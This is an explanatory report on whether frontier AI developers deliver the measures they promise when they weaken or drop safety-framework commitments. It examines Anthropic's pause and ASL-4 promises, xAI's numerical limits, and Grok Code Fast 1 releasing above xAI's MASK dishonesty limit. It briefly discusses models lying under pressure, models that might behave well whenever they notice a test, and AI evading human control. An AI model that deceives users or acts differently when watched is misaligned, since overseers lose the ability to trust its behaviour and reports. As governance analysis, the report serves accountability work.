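# Whether AI developers deliver the measures they promise when they drop safety commitments

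## What are AI safety commitments, and what does it mean to replace one?

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company that builds advanced AI about what it will do to keep its models from causing severe harm. Most large developers collect these commitments in a safety framework, a published policy on how the developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include helping people build biological weapons, cyberattacks on essential infrastructure, and AI systems that evade human control. Developers sometimes revise their frameworks to remove or weaken a commitment and offer a replacement measure, such as another safeguard or a promise to publish regular reports. For several large developers, there are now enough dated documents to check whether the promised replacements arrived on time and were about as strong as the commitments they replaced.

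### Who publishes safety frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first such policy that September and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. METR lists nine other publishers: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Zhu (2026) collected every public version of these documents for *Silent Revision* and found the same twelve publishers in September 2026.

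Much of the pressure for these commitments came from governments. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each signatory to publishing a framework by the next summit, in France. The framework was to name the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing could keep the risk below those thresholds.

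The deadline seems to have had some effect. According to the dates in Zhu's corpus, six companies (Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere) published their earliest known frameworks between 3 and 11 February 2025, the month of the French summit. xAI's was a draft, and the finished version came in August. Six of the original sixteen signatories, including IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung, appear in neither METR's list nor Zhu's.

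### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks centre on the if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The capability threshold is the ability to coach a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of success. Once a model has this ability, the required safeguards are to offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and to store its weights (the files that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If the safeguards are not ready, the consequence is that the developer should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until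 they are. In practice, that probably means pausing development when tests show that a model is getting close to the threshold.

People who disagree about whether or when models will become dangerous can sign the same conditional commitment, which is part of its appeal. Someone who expects dangerous models soon gets protection soon, while someone who never expects them has agreed to little more than testing. But the commitment then depends heavily on the tests. Nobody can run the decisive experiment of having novices build and release a weapon, so developers give models easier tasks and infer that a model that fails them is still far from the threshold. They can also leave a margin by acting when the tests suggest that a model is near the threshold.

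Real frameworks followed this pattern to different degrees. Under its Preparedness Framework at the time, OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored the risk remaining after safeguards as "medium" or lower. Anthropic set up AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered tiers of safeguards that get stricter as the number rises, modeled on the rules for biological laboratories. Its pause commitment, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, was to halt development or deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Google DeepMind named its thresholds but left safeguards to be chosen case by case, and said it intended to match safeguards to thresholds in a later version.

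### Voluntary, and open to revision by their authors

By METR's count at the end of 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve provided for their own revision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the policy as a "voluntary framework" and a "living document". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences, but it does not need a regulator's consent. Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise earlier versions too, and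 that it had warned in them that key commitments might go if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He grants that it was easy to get the impression Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most risk management in the AI industry as still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into legal requirements.

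A dropped safety commitment still seems worth investigating, even if the company was always free to rewrite it. The Seoul signatories accepted that their approaches might change, and undertook to tell the public what had changed and why. A company therefore does not break its word merely by revising its framework, but it does make a new claim, usually that the old rule had become unworkable or unnecessary and that something else would work better. Later events can support or undermine that claim.

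Vague commitments are a harder problem, because it is difficult to tell whether a company has kept them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's score of 34% was the highest, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for actions as serious as a pause. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, but the vague wording is a problem whatever one thinks of the scores. It matters even more when a company replaces a commitment, because a vague promise is easy to match, and it is hard to fault the replacement if that is vague too.

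### Four kinds of replacement

Developers have offered, or at least adopted, roughly four sorts of thing where an older commitment stood or where one might have been expected:

- A substitute safeguard, meaning a different protection against the same danger. In April 2026 Meta changed its response to a "high"-risk model from not releasing it to releasing it once mitigations had brought the risk down to moderate.
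- Requirements to be defined later. In its first RSP, Anthropic did not say what ASL-4 would involve, but committed to define it by the time it reached ASL-3.
- Reports or goals. When Anthropic removed the pause commitment in February 2026, it introduced Risk Reports, which are periodic public assessments of the catastrophic risk from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals that it says are not hard commitments.
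- An oversight body with some power to check the company. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised the LTBT to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

It is not always clear what counts as a replacement. Anthropic's promise about ASL-4 was a placeholder for a rule that nobody had yet written, so at first it replaced no existing commitment. Replacements can also be replaced later. In March 2025 the company dropped its general promise to define the evaluations for each level before it had models at that level, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

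Delivery also means something different for each kind of replacement. A developer delivers a substitute safeguard by putting it into operation, after which it may or may not stop misuse. A developer can publish a careful report on the promised day and still be free to do what the old rule forbade. We learn little from the date an oversight body was created until we know what it can block or demand.

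### Promised and inferred replacements

Meta provides one of the clearest examples of a promised replacement. In the change log of its new framework, the company named both the old commitment and the new one, writing that the measure for the high threshold had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

Until February 2026, Anthropic's RSP included a plan to audit the company's security programme through independent checks of its threat modelling, sample-based audits of whether controls worked, and break-in attempts by well-known outside experts. Version 3.0 omits the plan. The closest match Zhu found was a passage in a separate document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, about regular testing and independent review of the company's security controls. Anthropic's account of the revision does not connect the two, so the idea that the passage replaces the plan is an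 outsider's inference. Zhu first classed the plan as removed, then reclassed it as relocated after re-examining the same texts.

The new powers of the LTBT also do not count as a replacement, because Anthropic (2026) announced them in its version history without describing them as compensation for anything. An observer may still reasonably think they make up for some of what the company had given up two months earlier.

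This distinction matters because the two kinds of case help answer different questions. Suppose a company says it is dropping rule A because measure B will do the job better. That reason looks more credible if B arrives in full, and less credible if B never appears or appears in a much weaker form. If an observer picked out B instead, the company never used B to justify its decision, so whether B appears tells us almost nothing about whether the company meant what it said. Inferred replacements still help show whether the public has as much protection as before, because an unannounced safeguard protects people just as well as an announced one.

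Some cases fall in between. Before version 3.0, Anthropic promised to fully reassess a model once it was notably stronger on risk-relevant tests or had accumulated six months of other improvements. The company defined the first condition as a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms). From version 3.0 on, it promised Risk Reports every three to six months. The company announced the new schedule but did not mention that it had removed the compute trigger. Anthropic can be held to the schedule as a promise, but Zhu's view that the schedule replaces the trigger is an interpretation, though a sensible one.

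Developers do not usually replace commitments as clearly as Meta did. Among revisions for which the developer published some account, Zhu found 31 commitments that disappeared outright. In 23 of those cases, readers could not learn from the account that the commitment, or its class, had been dropped. Developers similarly did not explain six of the eight cases in which a commitment moved to another document or to a list of recommendations. These counts are somewhat uncertain because Zhu was the only human coder and checked the work with language models. Still, a company that has not told readers a commitment is gone can hardly have told them what will replace it, so promised replacements cover only part of what developers have given up.

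### The main revisions, by date

The table lists the revisions most relevant to the question, with dates from Zhu's corpus and Anthropic's change log. Anthropic's revisions fill more than half of it, partly because the company has published nine versions of its policy, while OpenAI and Meta have published two each. Anthropic also publishes dated goals, so readers can check whether it met them on time more easily than they can for other companies. The absence of missed deadlines should not count in favor of a developer that set none.

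| Date | Document | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, RSP 2.0 | Allowed interim measures when ASL-3 safeguards are not ready; stated those safeguards as outcomes in place of detailed controls |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic, RSP 2.1 | Exchanged the promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance for a general review of thresholds |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
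| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI, Risk Management Framework | Changed its commitment to outside testing of safeguards |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Allowed risk relative to competitors to inform deployment decisions |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.0 | Removed the pause commitment; introduced Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap |
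| 7 April 2026 | Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.2 | Gave the LTBT powers over outside review |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI, Frontier AI Framework | Exchanged a numerical limit on model dishonesty for qualitative criteria |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | Revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research |

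A developer can change a safety framework without changing its version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced its February framework with an edited file under the same version number. One edit narrowed the scope of the whole document from models that match or exceed frontier capabilities to only those that exceed them.

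## How can an outsider check whether a replacement arrived and is as strong?

An outsider can check most replacements by comparing the document that contains the old commitment with the one that contains the new measure. This is slow but not especially difficult, and it requires reading the documents themselves. For example, commentators disagreed about whether xAI's 2025 framework had kept its numerical thresholds, and only the text can settle that.

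### From promise to first use

The check runs from the old wording to the first occasion on which the new measure mattered:

1. Quote the old commitment from a dated copy. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer, like Meta, swapped the file and kept the version label, and could not retrieve three known versions at all.
2. Quote the promised replacement in the developer's own words, including the verb. "We will publish" and "we plan to publish" are different promises.
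3. Fix the due date. It may be a calendar date or an event, such as a model reaching a certain level. If the wording allows two dates, keep both.
4. Find the first evidence of delivery. For a report, this is the day of publication. For a safeguard, an announcement is only a claim, and a test result or a statement from someone outside the company is better.
5. Measure the interim gap, which is the time between the end of the old commitment and the start of its replacement, and list what the developer released during it. Three weeks with a major new model may matter more than three months without one.
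6. Compare the force of the two texts, meaning how tightly each one binds the developer and to what.
7. See whether the measure held the first time it should have applied.

The last step is worth the trouble because a new rule usually doesn't constrain the company that wrote it until a finished model fails the test and the company wants to release it anyway.

Six outcomes cover the cases that come up:

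| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Delivered | The promised measure was in place by its due date |
| Late | The due date passed first; if the measure has still not appeared, the delay keeps growing |
| Altered | Something arrived, but it differs from the promise in a way that changes what the developer has to do |
| Retired | The developer withdrew the promise, or withdrew the measure after delivering it |
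| Not yet due | The date or triggering event has not come |
| Unverifiable | Public evidence cannot settle the question |

One measure can have several of these outcomes. For example, a company might deliver a rule two months late and in altered form, then retire it the following year. A measure labeled "altered" can be stronger than the one promised.

If a developer says nothing about a replacement, an outsider should call it "unverifiable" rather than a failure, because the company may have good security and sensible reasons for not describing it in public. But a developer that wants credit for a replacement has to supply some evidence. If the promise had no due date, the verdict should include that too.

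### Comparing force

For the comparison of texts, Zhu provides a usable scheme. A change to a commitment is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- scope, meaning which models, risks or activities the commitment covers
- the threshold or trigger that sets it off
- the actor who has to do something, including any outside party
- the strength of the obligation
- how much the developer discloses, and to whom
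- the consequence that follows from a result

Zhu rates strength of obligation on a separate four-level scale. The top level includes "must", "will", "commit to" and plain statements of practice, such as "we test every model". Zhu includes plain statements at this level because policy documents normally express standing commitments in the present tense. The second level is "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", the third is "may", "could" and "consider", and the lowest is "recommend" and "encourage".

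The other dimensions matter because a developer can loosen a rule without changing its verb. Google DeepMind once described one of its thresholds for automated AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The later version says "from historical rates", with no figure or base period. The threshold remains, but it is much harder to show that a model has crossed it. Microsoft changed a different kind of trigger when it moved the scheduled discussion of how to improve its framework from every six months to at least every twelve.

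Zhu treats a list that begins with "including" as part of the commitment, so dropping an item counts as a material change. The developer can freely change a list that begins with "for example" or "e.g.", because it only illustrates the commitment. Much of the xAI case depends on this distinction.

Some commitments get stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Zhu codes all of these as weakened and flags them, which keeps the counting simple. When judging a single replacement, it is better to keep the six results separate, because there is no obvious way to weigh, for example, covering more models against dropping the outside testers.

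A bigger limitation is that the scheme matches each commitment to a later passage about the same subject. That works well when a developer rewrites a rule, but less well when it offers a different kind of measure, such as a report in place of a pause. The two texts will then differ on nearly every dimension, but the main dispute is whether the new measure protects people from the same danger.

### Equivalence tests for payment cards and aircraft

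Other industries have had to decide for decades whether a substitute safeguard is as strong as the original. Companies that handle payment cards, for example, follow a security standard called PCI DSS, which is maintained by a council that the big card brands founded. A company that cannot meet a requirement as written can use a compensating control instead if it documents a legitimate technical or business constraint. It must also show that the substitute meets the intent and rigour of the original requirement, defends about as well against the same risk, and deals with any additional risk created by departing from it. An assessor reviews the case, and again at each yearly assessment.

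Two of the conditions are particularly useful for AI commitments. The substitute has to go "above and beyond" what the standard already requires, so a company cannot offer something it was obliged to do anyway. An AI developer that dropped a promise of outside testing and pointed to the internal testing it had always done would fail this condition, however good the internal testing was, because nothing would have replaced the outside testers. Under the current standard, a compensating control also cannot make up for a requirement the company missed in the past, so a safeguard introduced in August would not make up for one missing when a model was released in July.

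US aviation has a similar test. Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new aircraft design, the applicant normally has to show that the design complies with every applicable airworthiness rule. If it does not literally comply with a rule, the FAA can still approve it if it finds that other features provide an equivalent level of safety. The agency writes a memorandum that identifies the rule and the compensating features and explains why it considers them sufficient. This happens before approval, so there should be no period in which neither the rule nor its substitute protects passengers.

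Under both tests, the party that wants to depart from the rule must name the original danger and explain how the new measure deals with it. Neither test requires the substitute to look like the original. This seems right, because a strict comparison of wording would be unfair to a developer that found a better way of doing the same job.

AI differs from these cases in two ways. Card companies and aircraft makers do not own the rules they depart from, whereas an AI developer can amend its own framework and then comply with the amended version. Engineers can also often estimate how likely a part is to fail, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how much risk a pause commitment removed, so whether a set of reports is equivalent to a pause will remain partly a matter of judgement. An outsider can still ask the assessor's questions, and a developer that never identified the risk the old rule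 dealt with has not made a case for equivalence.

### What the developers' own accounts leave out

Zhu tested how much an outsider can learn from a developer's change log by tracing 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies. For every material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

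Developers' published accounts usually don't make clear what changed. Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account, and these pairs contained 392 material changes. Developers did not clearly identify 252 of them, or 64%. The figure drops to 30% if developers get credit for at least mentioning the general class of commitment. The difference consists of cases like Microsoft's, where the company noted that it was "adjusting" how often it updates its framework but did not disclose that the interval had doubled.

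Long explanations did not help much. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0, at about 14,000 words, left 58 of 86 material changes unclear on the strict reading. Companies that listed more separate items did somewhat better, though eight pairs are too few to show much. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, was the reliable remedy. Anthropic has published redlines for most of its recent revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu traced one redlined revision in full and found that the markings showed all five material changes, while the two written summaries Anthropic published alongside it left out two of them. This is part of the case for Zhu's proposed legal duty to list every change.

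Excluding entirely new commitments, Zhu found 306 material changes across the twelve pairs, of which 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Eight of the 230 were relocations, six of them unannounced. Developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. That gap nearly disappears on the lenient reading, so companies seem to mention the general area in which they loosened a commitment without saying that they loosened it.

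The same revisions also added 173 new commitments, but Zhu did not ask whether any of them made up for something the developer had removed. The 75% therefore doesn't measure how often replacements fall short. If a company drops one strong rule and adds three weaker ones, the study records one removal and three additions, but not whether the public is better off.

The numbers are also somewhat uncertain because language models did all the reliability coding. Models from Anthropic's Claude family repeated the coding three times, recoded the disputed cases blind, and recoded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes, but much less on how well the developer had announced a change. On that question, two of the models scored 0.59 and 0.60 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, below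 the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

The lenient figure is the least reliable of the main results. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict figure only moved from 67% to 64%. Using Anthropic's models to grade Anthropic's documents could also bias the results, but leaving Anthropic out only lowers the weakening share to 67%, so the direction of the finding doesn't depend on those documents. Despite these doubts, it still makes sense for anyone checking a replacement to compare the texts first, then use the change log to find out what the company said about them.

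### Measuring whether companies keep their promises

Zhu measured only changes in wording, not whether companies broke their promises. The closest measure of compliance covers a different set of promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing by outsiders and protecting model weights. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored sixteen companies on each, using what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

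The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed up a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it, which is quite plausible for security. The study therefore groups undelivered promises with unverifiable ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that companies could usually disclose more without harming themselves. They suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part of it, which would give outsiders a document to look for and a date to expect it.

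The 53% figure also doesn't directly measure whether replacements arrive, since the White House commitments didn't replace earlier ones. It is better evidence that, in general, large companies leave outsiders unable to confirm about half of their public safety promises.

Broader report cards are less useful here because each grade sums up a company's whole approach to safety. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the largest developers had weakened key commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic ranked first with a C+, while xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and failed. Such grades can rise or fall without showing whether a company kept a particular promise, so an outsider has to check the individual documents.

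### xAI's promise of an updated framework

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, is a good case for the procedure because it published a short promise with a date. On 10 February 2025, xAI released a draft Risk Management Framework and wrote: "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." In the new version it intended to choose its tests for dangerous abilities and set limits on the results. Ten days later, xAI put out a second draft that repeated the promise and added an exception for information that people can easily find online.

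The due date was therefore 10 May or 20 May, depending on which draft one counts from. The final version appeared on 20 August, 102 or 92 days late. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* calls it six months late, counting from the deadline that companies accepted at the Seoul summit. Both figures are correct for the promise they refer to. The three-month promise was also worded as a "plan", which is on the second rung of the scale at best, so missing it is less serious than breaking a promise that said "will".

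xAI released its Grok 4 model in July, between the due date and the final version, and did so without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) described. It is tempting to say that Grok 4 escaped the draft's rules because the final version was late. The draft, however, applied only to models "not currently in development". In a data disclosure at the end of its next framework, xAI (2025) gave September 2024 as the approximate start of training for Grok 4. The draft would not have covered the model even if xAI had treated every line of it as binding. What the delay did was postpone the first xAI framework with no such exemption.

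Zhu compared the second draft with the August version and found 34 material changes. Seventeen weakened, removed or moved a commitment, ten strengthened one, and seven were new. xAI published no account of these or any other changes in its four framework revisions, which together contain 88 material changes. Zhu's 64% omission rate excludes all 88 because there was no account to check for omissions. A ranking of companies based on that rate would therefore leave out xAI, even though it explained none of its changes.

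The main changes look like this on the six dimensions:

| Dimension | February 2025 drafts | August 2025 framework | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models not yet in development | xAI's models in general | Stronger |
| Threshold | Eleven example figures beside blanks for the real ones | Two actual limits | Mixed |
| Actor | Internal and outside teams "will" attack the safeguards to test them | No commitment to outside testing of safeguards | Weaker |
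| Strength of obligation | Faced with an imminent threat, xAI "would" alert law enforcement, cut off users or shut the system down | xAI "may" do each of these | Weaker |
| Disclosure | Material changes to tests or limits made public within a reasonable period | A general intention to publish updates | Weaker |
| Consequence | Safeguards adequate only if results fall within the limits | Limits serve as criteria for deployment, but xAI balances "various factors" | Mixed |

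Some changes outside the table went in xAI's favour. The drafts listed filters on dangerous requests among the safeguards xAI might use, and by August it described them as part of its system. xAI had also said it intended to protect its models from thieves without state backing, and now claimed to have done so. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, calls this security claim "not credible" and points out that xAI offered no justification for it. The security commitment is worded more strongly than before, but outsiders can't verify it from the available evidence.

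### Did the numerical thresholds survive?

The same post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, says the biggest difference between the two versions is the loss of the draft's evaluation thresholds. Gallagher, drawing on the Midas Project's monitoring of company policies, writes that the August version included "a clear risk threshold". These two readings of a nine-page document seem to contradict each other.

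The texts show that each is right about a different set of tests. In the drafts, xAI listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, four in biology and two in hacking, each with a blank limit and an example, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for practical virology. None of those six limits appears in the August version, although xAI kept most of the tests. The drafts also contained an example limit on dishonesty, of less than 50%, and four more on whether a model valued things like power over people. xAI dropped those four but adopted the limit on dishonesty, still less than 50%, as a criterion for deploying a system (xAI, 2025). It also added a new limit, under which a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

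xAI replaced eleven placeholders with two limits, one of them new. By Zhu's rule about "e.g.", the placeholders were not yet thresholds, so xAI did not drop any. But xAI had said it intended to use the tests it was listing to set limits on malicious use, and it set none for hacking. The best label for that part of the promise is "altered".

The missing limits might not have done much good. Leading models had already exceeded several of the example limits when xAI published them. According to the draft's reference scores, the best models in January 2025 got 35.4% on the virology test, for which the example limit was 15%. The limits only make sense if xAI meant to test models with their safeguards switched on, and the draft was unclear about this. The AI Lab Watch post concedes that ability limits are unnecessary for biology and chemistry if xAI is relying on safeguards for safety. This defence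 is weaker for hacking, because xAI was then relying on its models' basic training to refuse criminal requests and on outside assessments that rated them below a human professional.

### Grok Code Fast 1 and the dishonesty limit

The new limit had its first test within a week. xAI measures dishonesty with a benchmark called MASK, in which a model answers the same question twice, once when asked neutrally and once under pressure to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model is counted as lying if it says yes to the tourist but no when asked neutrally.

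On 26 August 2025, six days after the framework, xAI released test results for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the limit of 50%. The model was already available through xAI's business service and outside partners.

xAI did not mention the limit in the card, but it did explain why the score didn't worry it. The company expected people to use the model for coding and not widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It also judged the overall risk to be low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 at tasks with dangerous uses. The high score, it suggested, might come partly from safety training that taught the model to answer everything except clearly prohibited requests.

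This explanation is a reasonable account of the risk, but it doesn't fit the rule, which xAI had applied to "system deployment" with no exemption for coding models or weaker ones. In the same card, xAI said it ran the general safety tests because people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models do.

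xAI had one better argument available. In the framework, xAI had written that the benefits of a particular type of release might conceivably outweigh the risk that one test identified. It could have invoked this clause, named the benefits and explained the decision. It didn't, and a reader of the card would not learn that a limit existed. On the public evidence, the rule failed the first time it should have applied.

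The breach probably created little danger. The AI Lab Watch post argues that MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it secretly pursues goals of its own. A model that did have such goals might behave well whenever it noticed a test, and it is hard to imagine a capable model mistaking the mammoth question for a real situation. The post also considers a 50% limit far too lenient, partly because evasive answers and refusals count as not lying. The breach is therefore weak evidence about the model's safety, but it is good evidence about whether xAI would delay a release to meet its own limit.

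Outsiders can't check whether this release meets the framework's other limit. That limit applies to a set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio, and the card contains no result for them. xAI did report in the card that the model answered none of the harmful requests in its general refusal test, which is separate from those questions.

Later models came closer to the dishonesty limit. Grok 4 Fast, which xAI released in September 2025, scored 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it didn't, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) presents skipping the reasoning as a feature for users who want speed. The model therefore passed only when it reasoned, and the framework had no rule about which mode counted. Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49%, according to Gallagher. The limit may have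 started to influence how xAI trained its models, or the company may simply have learned to report the setting that passed, and the scores alone don't show which.

### The end of the numerical limits

xAI wrote twice in the August framework that it planned to add thresholds tied to other tests, but gave no date. In December 2025, it published a new version that kept the same two limits and repeated the plan, but added no thresholds. On 30 June 2026, just over ten months after the dishonesty limit took effect, xAI removed both limits and the plan to add more (xAI, 2026).

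xAI replaced them with a general test, under which it will go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", with a margin for safety. The new test is broader in some respects, since it applies to the development of models as well as their release, covers four areas of risk, and makes the evaluation a precondition for public release. But xAI mentions risk tiers without giving any figures for them. Under this wording, nobody outside the company could have shown that the release of Grok Code Fast 1 broke a rule, because xAI alone decides what is acceptable.

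There is no record of these changes, although xAI is able to keep one. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, in August 2025 xAI quietly edited the Grok 4 model card to remove references to tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and left the "last updated" date unchanged. A year later its record-keeping had improved, at least for model cards. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a dated change log that includes a correction to the model's results on MASK, a test of dishonesty. xAI was still running this test six weeks after it stopped publishing a limit on the score.

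## Were the requirements for higher risk tiers defined before they were needed?

xAI was not alone in publishing a framework with blanks in it. Anthropic and OpenAI both published frameworks that left the safeguards for their most dangerous future models to be worked out later. That was reasonable enough, since nobody in 2023 knew how to secure a model several generations ahead. But a blank like this is only harmless if the company fills it before it has a model that needs the safeguards. Once the model exists, the people writing the requirement know what it can do and what a delay would cost, and they will be tempted to write something the model already meets.

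### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

In its first RSP, Anthropic defined ASL-2, which covered the models it had, and ASL-3, the next level up. It promised that before training ASL-3 models, it would define which capabilities required ASL-4 and write "warning sign evaluations", tests to show when a model was getting close to those capabilities. The rules would then always be one level ahead of the models.

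In version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic redefined the levels. An ASL had been both a category of model and a set of precautions. It became only a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which set a model needed. In version 2.1, in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to write the next level's evaluations in advance, added a higher threshold for weapons, and split its threshold for automated AI research in two.

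Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025 and tied two thresholds to ASL-4. A model would cross the first, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would cross the second, AI R&D-5, if it could make AI systems improve dramatically faster. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards for deployment and security, and planned to describe them "in a future update". For AI R&D-5 it required at least ASL-4 security, which it described only as protection against state-level attackers stealing the model's weights.

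Anthropic also gave itself a later deadline. It would describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. The company could therefore finish writing the requirements the day before it needed them, rather than a full level ahead as it had promised in 2023.

### Claude Opus 4 and the argument over what Anthropic had promised

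About a week after version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The company called the protections a precaution. It had not determined whether the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but it couldn't rule that out, and its policy was to treat any such model as if it had. Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4.

A journalist asked Anthropic how it could have reached ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The journalist answered that the original promise had also included warning sign evaluations, and that Anthropic had published no detailed ones.

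Anthropic is right about the thresholds. A company can judge that a model doesn't need ASL-4 before designing ASL-4, just as a town can tell that a river is below flood level before building a flood barrier.

The critics are mostly right about the tests. Anthropic did keep something like a warning sign for AI research, which was whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, but it named no equivalent for CBRN-4. It promised to run tests that would give strong evidence, but that leaves the choice of tests until testers already have the model. Both sides were also arguing about thresholds and tests rather than the safeguards, which are what would protect people.

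Anthropic dropped the promise about evaluations less than two months before it released Opus 4 in May. The model was very likely in training by the end of March, so the promise probably came due while it was still in force, which makes Anthropic's position somewhat worse. Anthropic can truthfully reply that it didn't know it was training an ASL-3 model, and that at release it still hadn't decided whether Opus 4 was one. But a promise to prepare before training is only useful if the company acts on a forecast.

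Anthropic's best defence is that tests written far in advance tend to be bad. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several small lapses. It had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy because it thought it had better ones. In another domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy, because it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques. If Anthropic struggled to specify tests in advance for the next risk level, it would presumably have struggled more with the level after that.

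This seems like a decent reason to promise less about tests, but it doesn't excuse doing so quietly. In its version history, Anthropic said it had adopted a new commitment to re-evaluate its thresholds, but didn't say it had given up an old one. Readers had to find that in a redline linked from the same page.

Anthropic never published the description of ASL-4. Version 3.0, the next update after version 2.2, came a little over nine months later and contains no ASL-4 standard. The company may not have missed its 2025 deadline, at least for AI research, since it judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached even the lower of the two research thresholds. It withdrew the promise before the deadline came. Anthropic used numbered safety levels for almost two and a half years, but in that time it said little about ASL-4 beyond naming it and mentioning theft by state-level actors.

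### The exclusion of sophisticated insiders

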